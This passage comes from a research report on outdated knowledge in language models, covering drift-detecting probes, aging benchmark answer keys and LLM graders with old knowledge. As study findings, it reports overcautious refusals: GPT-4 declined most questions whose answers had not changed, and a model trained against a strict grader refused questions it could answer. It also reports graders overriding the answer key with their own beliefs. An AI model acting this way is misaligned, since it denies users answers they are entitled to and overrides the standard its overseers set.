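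The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 questions from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations the model had learned. In one example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training text. For Llama, existing detectors scored 0.48–0.69 on errors that depended on such associations, compared with 0.86–0.93 on errors that had little to do with the subject.

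An outdated answer is much like the Chicago error, since the training text links B with the team just as it links Obama with Chicago. Cheang and colleagues didn't test outdated answers separately, but their result explains why a truth probe is likely to accept them as true. They also trained Llama to decline the questions it had got wrong. It learned to decline 82% of the questions where its error was unrelated to the subject, but only 33% of those where it had relied on a learned association.

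Models tend to be less confident about facts that can change, but the difference is too small to reliably reveal an outdated answer. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared changeable and unchanging facts in six models. The chat version of Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 88% for facts with a single fixed answer and 79% for changeable facts. Its accuracy score fell much further, from 56 to 32 out of 100. Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17–0.35 between a model's uncertainty and whether a question's answer can change. *HACK* (2025) also describes models that give wrong answers with high certainty even when their weights contain the correct fact.

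### A probe trained to detect changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a fact had drifted since the model's cutoff. Their 3,511 queries concern 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The six models had 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, the researchers followed these steps:

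1. Ask each question and save the hidden state h at the start of the answer.
2. Use the dated records in Wikidata to label each query as drifted or not drifted for that model.
3. Train the probe on 80% of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 20%, so that no fact appears in both groups.

The probe calculates a score from the hidden state,

score = w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score predicts drift.

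The year in a question could reveal the label, because most questions about drifted facts concerned years after the cutoff. The probe scored 0.94–0.98 when the researchers included all years from 2010 to 2026, but only 0.80–0.93 when they trained and tested it solely on years after each model's cutoff.

This control may not remove the clue completely. The paper labels a query as drifted if the person who held the post in the year in question took over after the cutoff, so queries about 2026 are more likely to be labelled as drifted than queries about 2023. But deleting temporal words from the questions lowered the average score only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the probe doesn't depend mainly on those words.

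The table compares the probe with existing checks on the same task.

| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k margin | How far the most likely token leads | 0.49 |
| Token entropy | Spread of the token probabilities | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.54 |
| CCS | Truth, from hidden states | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | Truth, from hidden states | 0.55 |
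| SEP | Semantic entropy, estimated from hidden states | 0.56 |
| Drift probe | Drift, from hidden states | 0.87 |

The existing checks were at a disadvantage because they were built to find wrong answers, not changed facts. The models had little information about many of these posts. About 59% of all their answers were wrong, concerned facts that hadn't drifted, and matched no earlier office-holder. A good measure of uncertainty should flag those answers as readily as it flags made-up names for drifted facts, so its score for detecting drift would stay close to 0.5.

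Limiting the comparison to outdated answers gives a fairer test of entropy. The researchers looked at answers about drifted facts that named someone who had left before the cutoff. Flagging only answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55% of these outdated answers, and 31% of all the outdated answers had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. The 31% would be 50% if outdated and correct answers had the same entropy, so entropy does give some warning.

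The drift probe also misses many outdated answers. If a model with a 2024 cutoff names B instead of C, its answer is outdated, but the fact hasn't changed since the cutoff. The probe gave such answers negative scores on average, as it was trained to do. By the earlier counts, these errors were more common than outdated answers about facts that had changed since the cutoff.

### Is drift separate from uncertainty?

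The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Elbadry and colleagues compared the direction of the drift probe, w_d, with that of a probe for correctness, w_c, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (w_d · w_c) / (‖w_d‖ ‖w_c‖).

A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The researchers made the same comparison with a probe for uncertainty. In all six models, both cosines were between −0.09 and 0.09, so the angles were within about five degrees of a right angle.

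This is weak evidence on its own. A hidden state in models of this size contains thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. The probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular, even though their scores were correlated (−0.13 to −0.40).

The researchers therefore removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and trained a new drift probe on what was left. Its AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Removing ten directions for correctness, or ten for uncertainty, changed it by no more than 0.006, so the probe evidently doesn't need those directions to detect drift. But correctness was also easy to detect after they removed the other two directions, so the test can't show that drift is completely independent of uncertainty.

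### How can a model signal a change it never saw?

A model with a 2022 cutoff can't have learned about C's appointment in 2023. If a probe can still detect that the fact has changed, it must be using other information in the hidden states.

Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs can be a few months too early, so some of the changes may have reached the training data. News reports may also announce a coach's departure before it happens. Either could help with changes close to the cutoff, but not with those that came years later.

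A more general explanation is that the probe forecasts change. A club that often replaces its coach has probably done so again since the cutoff, and a model could learn this from the club's history without any news of the latest appointment. To test this explanation, Elbadry and colleagues calculated a score from each fact's history alone:

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − cutoff)].

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the date in the question. A club that changed coach four times in 16 years has ρ = 0.25. For a question about a date two years after the cutoff,

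s = 1 − exp(−0.25 × 2) = 0.39,

so there is a 39% chance that the club has changed coach at least once. Like the earlier formula (1 − u)ⁿ, this assumes that a change is equally likely at any time.

The formula uses nothing from the model, yet it scored 0.709 on the 92% of queries whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. That was better than every confidence check. The drift probe scored 0.905 on the same queries.

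| Kind of fact | Formula | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair of an organisation | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner of a company | 0.652 | 0.808 |

For the other 8% of queries, ρ is 0 and the formula gives every fact the same score, so it can do no better than chance. The probe scored 0.777 on these queries.

The probe therefore uses more than the average rate of change, but its output may still be a forecast. The crude formula ignores how long the current holder has served, when the next election is due and whether a coach's team is losing, all of which a model may have learned before its cutoff. A stronger comparison would give a forecasting program the same details and test whether the probe still did better.

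Other evidence suggests that hidden states do contain information about how changeable a fact is. Fierro and colleagues trained probes to separate changeable facts from fixed ones and tested them on kinds of fact not in the probes' training set. The probes were right 74–89% of the time, compared with 60–64% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the prompts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) checked *MuLan*'s findings with a different evaluation method and confirmed that models are less accurate on changeable facts.

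All four kinds of fact in the main test can change, so a split between changeable and fixed facts can't explain the drift result. The probe would need to estimate how soon each fact was likely to change. The probe also did better on facts that often appear near dates in Dolma, a public corpus the researchers used as a substitute for the models' training data. It scored 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. A forecast based on what the model had learned about each post's history would produce this pattern.

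A good forecast would still help a developer choose which answers to check. But a high score would then mean that the fact has probably changed, and the probe would miss unexpected changes, such as a coach leaving after a month.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects what each model has learned. They tested this with pairs of models that had different training cutoffs, using facts that had changed after the earlier cutoff but before the later one. Both models received the same questions, and each model's own probe scored its hidden states. The earlier model nearly always got the higher score.

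| Earlier model (cutoff) | Later model (cutoff) | Queries | Earlier model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (September 2022) | Qwen2.5 7B (June 2024) | 985 | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 7B (September 2022) | Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) | 984 | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | Llama 3.1 8B (December 2023) | 128 | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (December 2023) | Qwen2.5 7B (June 2024) | 241 | 97.5% |

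The questions were identical, so their wording can't explain the difference. But the difference could come from how the researchers trained the probes. They trained each probe on labels for its own model, and those labels were opposite for every fact in this test. If both probes had memorised their labels, the earlier model would have scored higher every time, whatever the models had learned.

Memorising is possible only if the test included facts the probes were trained on. This seems likely, because two of the comparisons used more than 980 queries, while a 20% test set would contain only about 700 of the 3,511. The results are also surprisingly high for unseen facts, since Gemma's probe scored only 0.80 on unseen facts in the main test. Scoring every fact with a probe that hadn't been trained on it would remove this concern, but the paper doesn't describe doing so for this test.

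The paper also reports no comparison for facts that stayed the same between the two cutoffs. Such facts would have the same label for both models, so the earlier model shouldn't consistently score higher. If it did, the difference would come from how the two probes set their scores.

Even with unseen facts, the test couldn't rule out forecasting. Suppose B had coached the team for two years when the earlier model's training data ended, while C had just arrived when the later model's data ended. Forecasting alone would result in a higher score for the earlier model, because B was more likely to leave soon.

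### Why another detector failed

Hossain and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states, but their probes scored only 0.47–0.66. Both studies tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on which Hossain and colleagues' conflict detector scored 0.60 and the other study's drift probe scored 0.92.

Unlike the drift probe, Hossain and colleagues' probe was meant to detect conflicts, in which a model has learned both the old and new answers but tends to give the old one. Conflicts usually require the change to have happened before the cutoff, whereas drift happens afterwards. The drift probe is meant to flag "B" from a model with a 2022 cutoff, and the conflict probe to flag it from a model with a 2024 cutoff that has also learned about C.

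The probes for detecting conflicts may have had a harder task because they used the hidden state at the end of an undated question, before the model had produced any of its answer. Conflicts were also rare, at 2–7% of the records, so the probes had few examples to learn from. At the researchers' main setting, the probes found only 3–23% of the conflicts. Hossain and colleagues consider the detection problem unsolved, so there is no reliable check for a model that has learned the new name but outputs the old one.

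Their scores also depended on the choice of test data. In an earlier version of the test, records about the same office could appear in both the training and test sets, and the scores were 0.03–0.13 higher. A similar overlap may have raised the scores in the cross-model comparison of drift probes.

### Predicting how long an answer will last

An earlier approach doesn't need hidden states at all. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a separate model to predict how long a fact would stay true. They then reduced the original model's confidence c according to the time m since its training:

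adjusted confidence = c × P(d ≥ m),

where d is how long the fact lasts. If a model is 90% confident in "B" and there is a 40% chance that a coach lasts at least three years, its adjusted confidence after three years is 36%.

They tested the method on 322 questions, including 157 whose answers changed between 2018 and 2021. One system, T5, answered from its weights, while another, DPR, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy in 2021; a smaller gap is better.

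| | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Confidence set to zero for every changed fact | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general, especially for DPR. The method did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. T5's AUROC stayed at about 0.77, and DPR's rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

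Predicted durations were more useful for deciding when to search. Zhang and Choi used T5's answer unless the predicted duration implied at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed. In that case, they searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. They searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all answers right, compared with 19.6% when they used DPR to search every time and 17.4% with T5 alone.

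The method can't predict that a fact will change unusually early. It also doesn't account for when an answer first became true, so it treats a newly appointed coach the same as one who has served for years.

General caution is a poor substitute for such an estimate. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

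The classifier from Pletenev and colleagues has the simpler task of deciding from a question's text whether the answer can change. It scored 0.91 out of 1 across seven languages, compared with 0.88 for the best of 12 language models. However, its output was no better than chance at predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly (0.47–0.52). Many changeable questions have answers that haven't changed yet, and a model can be wrong about permanent facts too.

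### What selective checking gains

A system that can't check every answer can check the ones most likely to be outdated. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by ranking the test queries with each method and checking the top 20%.

| Method used to choose queries | Outdated answers caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
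| Change-rate formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The drift probe caught 18 percentage points more of the outdated answers than first-token entropy did, but it still missed 37% of them. Its lead was only 4 points for facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where it caught 48% and entropy caught 44%.

The simulation assumed that every check returned the correct answer. In practice, a search may return an old page, or the model may give too little weight to a current one. If checking corrected only 90% of the outdated answers that were checked, the share of all outdated answers corrected would fall from 63% to about 57%.

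The gain in overall accuracy was smaller. With 20% of the queries checked, accuracy was 76.5% when the drift probe selected them, 73.0% when entropy was used and 71.7% when they were chosen at random. The random-choice result implies that accuracy was about 65% without any checks, so the probe found roughly a third of all wrong answers. But no model answered more than about 23% of the queries correctly in the paper's main results, which is hard to reconcile with 65%, so the accuracy figures should be treated with caution.

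To use the drift probe, a developer needs access to the model's hidden states and a set of dated facts to train it on. An approximate training cutoff is enough. On a larger set of 18 kinds of fact, allowing for an error of up to 12 months in the cutoff lowered the average score only from 0.88 to 0.84. Developers who build on a closed model usually can't see its hidden states, but they can use the change-rate formula if they have a dated history of each fact.

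## How do changing facts distort the testing of models?

To sort answers into current, outdated and invented, a benchmark needs a dated history of each fact. Most have only questions and an answer key, the stored answers that software compares with a model's answers. The key for SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the country with the most people. India now has the most people, so the benchmark marks "India" wrong and "China" right.

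In the earlier notation, the answer key contains a(f, d), where d is the date when someone wrote or last checked the key. A user wants a(f, today). If the two answers differ, a model with current knowledge is marked wrong and a model with old knowledge is marked right.

### Measuring the effect of an old key

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for both errors in five popular benchmarks published between 2017 and 2023. They tested GPT-4o mini and seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights, in four steps:

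1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change.
2. Software searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025.
3. The eight models answered the same questions.
4. A grader, which is a language model that marks answers, compared each model's answer with the key and with the search result.

Let m be the model's answer, k the answer in the key and w the current answer. The researchers defined three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

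dataset drift score = share with k ≠ w

evaluation misleading rate = share with m = w and m ≠ k

temporal alignment gap = (share with m = w) − (share with m = k)

The drift score describes the benchmark alone. The misleading rate counts up-to-date answers that the benchmark marks wrong. The gap compares how often a model is actually correct with how often the benchmark marks it correct.

The gap can be split into two parts. Answers that match the current answer either match the key as well or match only the current answer. Answers that match the key divide in the same way:

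share with m = w = (share with m = w = k) + (share with m = w ≠ k)

share with m = k = (share with m = w = k) + (share with m = k ≠ w)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the answers that match both:

gap = misleading rate − share matching only the old key.

Here is how this works for two invented models and 100 time-sensitive questions, 30 of which have an outdated key:

| | Model X | Model Y |
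|---|---|---|
| Matches both the key and the current answer | 40 | 40 |
| Matches only the current answer | 12 | 4 |
| Matches only the old key | 10 | 18 |
| Matches neither | 38 | 38 |
| Benchmark score | 50 | 58 |
| Really correct | 52 | 44 |
| Temporal alignment gap | +2 | −14 |

The benchmark puts Y ahead by eight points, although X has eight more correct answers. It marks 12 of X's correct answers wrong and 10 of X's outdated answers right. These errors nearly cancel, so X's score is almost right. A score close to the true one therefore doesn't show that the answer key is up to date.

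In the real tests, the misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%, depending on the model and benchmark. The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations, meaning that the model's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the answer key.

### How much of a benchmark is out of date?

Jiang and colleagues report that 24–64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated. The table gives their figures, and the last column shows the outdated answers as a share of each whole benchmark.

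| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Of those, outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column comes from an anonymous reviewer, who objected that the paper left out this more modest result. Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole benchmark is the wrong base because the errors occur only among time-sensitive questions. Judging whether a model is up to date does require the time-sensitive base, but measuring how far an overall score is off requires the whole benchmark. On Natural Questions, replacing the old answer key with the search results would raise GPT-4o mini's overall score by only about 1.3 percentage points.

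The 64% figure for BoolQ is surprising because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a key wrong that often would be less accurate than a coin toss. The figure also conflicts with the paper's other results. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% on which it didn't match the key, so it matched both on 60.7%. The key is still current for those questions, so at most 39.3% of it can be outdated.

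The same results also show that at least 29.8% of the answer key is outdated. GPT-4o mini matched only the current answer on 17.1% of the questions and only the key on 12.7%, and the key and the current answer must differ in both cases. The true figure for BoolQ is therefore about 30–39% of these questions, or 4–5% of the whole benchmark.

For Natural Questions, this method gives a minimum of 35%, well above the published 24%. The two doubtful figures, 63.78% and 24.19%, exactly match the shares of current answers that the paper gives for Qwen2.5 14B on the same two benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. Both ends of the 24–64% range therefore look wrong, although the other evidence still points to many old answers.

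Errors in the method could move the true figures in either direction:

- The model that picked the time-sensitive questions missed none in a sample of 150 that people had labelled. But about one in six of the questions it picked had a fixed answer, which would lower the measured drift.
- Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 search results to be accurate. A wrong search result can make a current key look outdated.
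- The search software accepted evidence that was "not the most recent" if it gave a reasonable answer. This could hide real changes.

Two of the models tested, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, also helped produce the "current" answers from the search results. If either filled gaps in the search results from its training data, its test answers would later match its own mistakes. The paper reports that these two models had relatively high misleading rates and attributes this to their newer knowledge, but some of the effect could come from their role in producing the answers.

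Some answer keys may have been flawed from the start rather than made outdated by later changes. Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The answer in the key is "yes", while the current answer is that viewers can watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. But the old passage supplied with the question also describes payment as a way to avoid adverts, so the key may already have been wrong or ambiguous in 2019.

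These benchmarks remain popular despite their age. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024 alone.

### When the test supplies the old answer

BoolQ normally includes a short Wikipedia passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of these passages by running the time-sensitive questions with and without them. The table shows the temporal alignment gap, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. A negative number means a model's answers matched the answer key more often than they matched the current answers.

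| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 | −14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.7 | −13.6 |

The passages moved seven of the eight models towards the old answers, while Llama 2 hardly changed. Ministral moved the furthest, by almost 21 points. The four models that had agreed with current facts more often than with the answer key now agreed more often with the key. Outdated documents pull a model with web search towards old answers in the same way, but here the test itself supplies the documents.

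The shift isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because BoolQ is designed to test reading, and a model that reads an old passage correctly should give the old answer. A perfect reader would match the answer key every time, so its gap would be the negative of the drift score, or about −30 to −39 points. The distortion arises when someone reports the result as a measure of factual knowledge. A developer who trained a model to ignore old passages would see its BoolQ score fall even as its answers became more accurate.

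### What a single accuracy score combines

Even with a current key, a wrong mark doesn't reveal what went wrong. In the earlier football example, coach C replaced coach B in 2023, and D never had the job. A benchmark asks who coaches the team now:

| Situation | Model's answer | Key | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data ended before C's appointment | B | C | Wrong |
| The model learned both names but favours the old one | B | C | Wrong |
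| The model invents a name | D | C | Wrong |
| The model is current but the key is old | C | B | Wrong |
| The model and the key are both old | B | B | Right |

A developer who sees only the score can't tell which fix is needed. The first model needs new information, while the second may only need a date in the question, as Hossain and colleagues found. The third should decline to answer or look the name up. In the last two cases, the answer key needs correcting.

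The last case is the hardest to notice. People who review a benchmark often start with the questions that good models get wrong, but those questions reveal an outdated key only if the models are more current than the key. If every model learned from text of the same period as the key, they will all score well by giving the same outdated answers.

To distinguish the first three cases, a benchmark needs more than the current answer to each question. A list of former coaches would separate "B" from "D". Elbadry and colleagues built their own dataset because earlier collections of dated questions lacked such complete histories. A second, dated version of the question would help to separate a model that never learned about C from one that did.

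### Rankings that depend on the standard

A model's rank can change with the period against which a test marks it. Suppose model P's training data ended in 2022 and it learned 80% of a set of facts correctly. Model Q's data ended in 2025, and it learned 70%. Between those dates, 30% of the facts changed, and none has changed since. If the changes affected known and unknown facts equally, the scores would be:

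| Marked against | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training period | 80% | 70% |
| The world in 2026 | 56% | 70% |

P learned its training data better, but Q is more useful for questions about the present. An old answer key would favour P for a third reason: the key comes from the same period as P's training data.

The results from Jiang and colleagues include a real reversal of this kind. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, without the passages, Llama 3.1 8B matched the answer key 70% of the time and Ministral 8B 55%. Against the current answers, Ministral scored 60% and Llama 58%. Errors in the search results could explain that 2-point difference, but Llama's 15-point lead still disappeared.

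Models also rank differently on tests of reading, memory and search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on several tasks, including writing long answers that agreed with a supplied document, answering short factual questions without tools, and answering questions with access to web search.

| | Supplied documents | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
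| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash would be the better choice for summarising reports, and o3 for finding facts on the web. The leaderboard's headline score is a poor guide for either use because it averages these three results with a fourth, for questions about images. On that average, o3 scores slightly higher than Flash (52.0 versus 50.4).

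The three tests used different questions, so old knowledge explains at most part of the difference. A model that follows documents closely will do well on the first test even if the documents are years old. The memory test uses only answers that appear in Wikipedia, on the assumption that every model has learned from it.

### Benchmarks designed for changing facts

Benchmark designers have tried four main ways of dealing with change:

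| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts that don't change | When was a painter born? | The key lasts | Doesn't test current knowledge |
| A date in every question | Who coached the team in March 2024? | The key lasts | The date helps the model |
| Regular updates to the key or questions | Who coaches the team now? | Tests current knowledge | Scores from different years aren't comparable |
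| New questions for every test | 5,000 questions written from Wikipedia | Models can't memorise the questions | Nobody can repeat the exact test later |

OpenAI took the first approach in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions released in late 2024. Question writers for *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, had to check every fact as of 31 December 2023 and avoid "drifting" facts, such as the current champion, unless the question stated a period that fixed the answer.

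A test's answer key can be wrong even when the facts don't change. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect answers and many near-duplicate questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. When they removed or corrected questions whose sources disagreed, and accepted a range of values for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, though the model hadn't changed.

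A common way of keeping benchmarks difficult could have made the original problems worse. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key looks difficult because every accurate model fails it, so this selection tends to keep bad keys. The team's later check for conflicting sources should have removed many of these keys. Without such a check, a benchmark of changeable facts that favoured difficult questions would collect outdated keys in the same way.

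A fixed set of test questions also becomes less useful once it is online, because developers collect training text from the web. Bang and colleagues concluded that models had learned from TruthfulQA's questions, making high scores uninformative, and that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. If a model memorises an outdated answer key, its score rises and it becomes more likely to repeat the old answers to users.

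The FACTS researchers keep part of each test private to try to prevent this. Their memory test has 2,104 questions, half of them unpublished, and the data-science site Kaggle runs every evaluation. Outsiders can't check the private half for outdated or incorrect answers, so the test's maintainers have to do that.

A benchmark can include facts that change if its questions state a date. The answer to "Who coached the team in March 2024?" will never change. Pęzik and colleagues used dated events to look for training cutoffs, with about seven questions for each week from 2021 onwards. The answers in such a set stay correct, but the set stops covering the latest period unless someone adds new questions.

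Adding a date to a test question also makes the test different from ordinary use, because people rarely give one and it can change a model's answer. A model might therefore do well on questions that include a date and still give most users the outdated answer.

In regularly updated benchmarks, the model gets the question as a user would ask it. The best-known examples are FreshQA, from the study by Vu and colleagues described earlier, and RealTime QA, which covers recent news. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) cites a more recent one, DynaQuest (2025), designed to reflect real-world changes.

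*BlindToChange* (2026) asks about people who died or changed jobs after the reported cutoff of every model in the test. None of the models should have the new fact in its weights, so a correct answer should come from searching. When a model gives an outdated answer, an ordinary accuracy score can't show whether it had learned the new fact but favoured the old one, and this test largely rules that out. The latest reported cutoff among the tested models was January 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data run to June 2026, may have learned about some of these events, so a fair test of newer models will need questions about later events.

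Updating an answer key can be cheap. The software that Jiang and colleagues used cost $49.53 for 798 questions from Natural Questions, about six cents each, and almost all of that was for web searches. But their sample suggests that about one in ten of the new answers is wrong, so people still have to check them, and the six cents doesn't include that work.

The larger problem is that scores from different years don't measure the same thing. Model P from the earlier example would score 80% against a 2022 answer key and 56% against a 2026 key, with the same weights. A newer model that scores 65% against the 2026 key is nine points better than P, but it would look 15 points worse if compared with P's published score of 80%. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same version of the test. That becomes impossible when a company retires the older model, and it's difficult for models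 with web search because the web has changed too.

For the short-answer part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues have a language model write new questions and answers before each test instead of using a fixed set. To keep the difficulty steady, the software takes 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten groups, ranging from obscure subjects to well-known ones. Over three runs with different questions, a model's scores had an average standard deviation of less than 1.01%, so results from different sets are reasonably comparable.

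In a sample that the researchers checked, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct. At that rate, a set of 5,000 would contain about 140 wrong answers. The grader also misjudged about 4% of the answers it assessed. These errors matter little when one model scores 53% and another 25%, but they could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

HalluLens generates new questions from pages in a collection published in 2023, so even a question written today can have a three-year-old answer. This suits HalluLens, which compares a model's answers with the training data, but it would be a serious fault in a test of whether those answers are true now.

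### Graders with old knowledge

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader because answers can be worded in many ways. The grader also has a training cutoff. Suppose a benchmark updates its key for PayPal's chief executive from "Alex Chriss" to "Enrique Lores", but the grader's training data names only Chriss in that role. The grader might mark "Lores" wrong even though it matches the key.

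The closest evidence comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced correct answers in four question sets with false ones and told 13 graders to mark answers against the altered key. For a question about the best goalkeeper, a random replacement might be an unrelated person, and a plausible one might be another goalkeeper. Each grader saw equal numbers of answers that matched the key and answers that didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

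The table shows how far accuracy fell on questions from FreshQA when the key changed.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 3.8 points | No fall |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

The graders did worst when both the key and the answer contained the replacement, often rejecting an answer that plainly matched the key. When the researchers instead replaced the key with the answer the grader itself would have given, performance barely fell. This suggests that the graders could do the task but relied too heavily on their own knowledge.

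Real updates are more like the plausible replacements, since one chief executive follows another, and those replacements made most graders in the table only slightly less accurate. The effect was also weaker for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones, perhaps because models are less confident about facts that keep changing. Every replacement in the main test was false, unlike a correctly updated key. The study therefore shows that some graders overrule a key that conflicts with what they learned in training, but it doesn't measure how often they reject correct updates.

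Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on the random FreshQA replacements from 32.8 to 21.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop on plausible replacements to 2.1 points but increased the drop on random ones to 35.0 points.

Pęzik and colleagues limited the risk by scoring answers only on their agreement with the answer key. Their grader also rated factual accuracy and relevance, but they didn't use those ratings. The grader was a version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025, and some of the questions concerned later events, so it couldn't have judged the accuracy of those answers from memory.

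Answers that mention both the old fact and the new one are also hard to grade. Haas and colleagues had a grader mark the same answers ten times and found that its marks often varied when a correct answer included extra information. A helpful reply about the football team might be "C, who replaced B in 2023". If the answer key lists "B", a grader could accept the reply because it contains that name or reject it because it gives C as the coach. *BlindToChange* reports that the hardest answers for its grader to judge were similar ones, in which an acceptable answer still mentions the person who has died or left a job, usually with a note about the change.

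A grader without an answer key must rely on its memory or a search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3 14B confidently accepted false answers from memory but rejected them after searching the web. In one, it had agreed that Chad's flag was plain green, but the plain green flag was Libya's. A search can also fail if the grader finds irrelevant pages or misreads a relevant one.

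An incomplete official record can make a grader worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer being graded cited the replaced standard. The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents but were not told that one had replaced the other. The researchers then deleted half the entries from a record of replacements and showed the graders a line from it. For the 24 standards with deleted entries, the record wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

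| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The graders accepted nearly all of the same citations when the question's date came before the replacement, so they weren't objecting to documents just for being old. When given the record, they mostly passed the outdated answers without comment. When warned that the record might be incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the outdated answers they had missed because of it, but Gemma caught few. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

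The graders in this test relied too heavily on the record, whereas those in the study by Lee and colleagues didn't rely enough on the answer key. This may be because a model's training is unlikely to give it a firm answer about which technical standard is in force, but may give it a very firm one about a well-known fact.

A new model can also learn a grader's mistakes, because developers use graders to reward answers during training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". In a training set of 750 questions, one strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't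 know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time.

Those few verdicts were enough to cause the change. Reversing only a more lenient grader's verdicts on the 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy and overall refusal rate didn't reveal that it had stopped answering one kind of question. Yue and Vance didn't test recent facts, but a grader that treats every appointment after its own cutoff as doubtful would reject correct answers in a similar pattern. It could train a newer model to decline questions about current office-holders even when that model had learned their names.

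## What can developers do about facts that may have changed?

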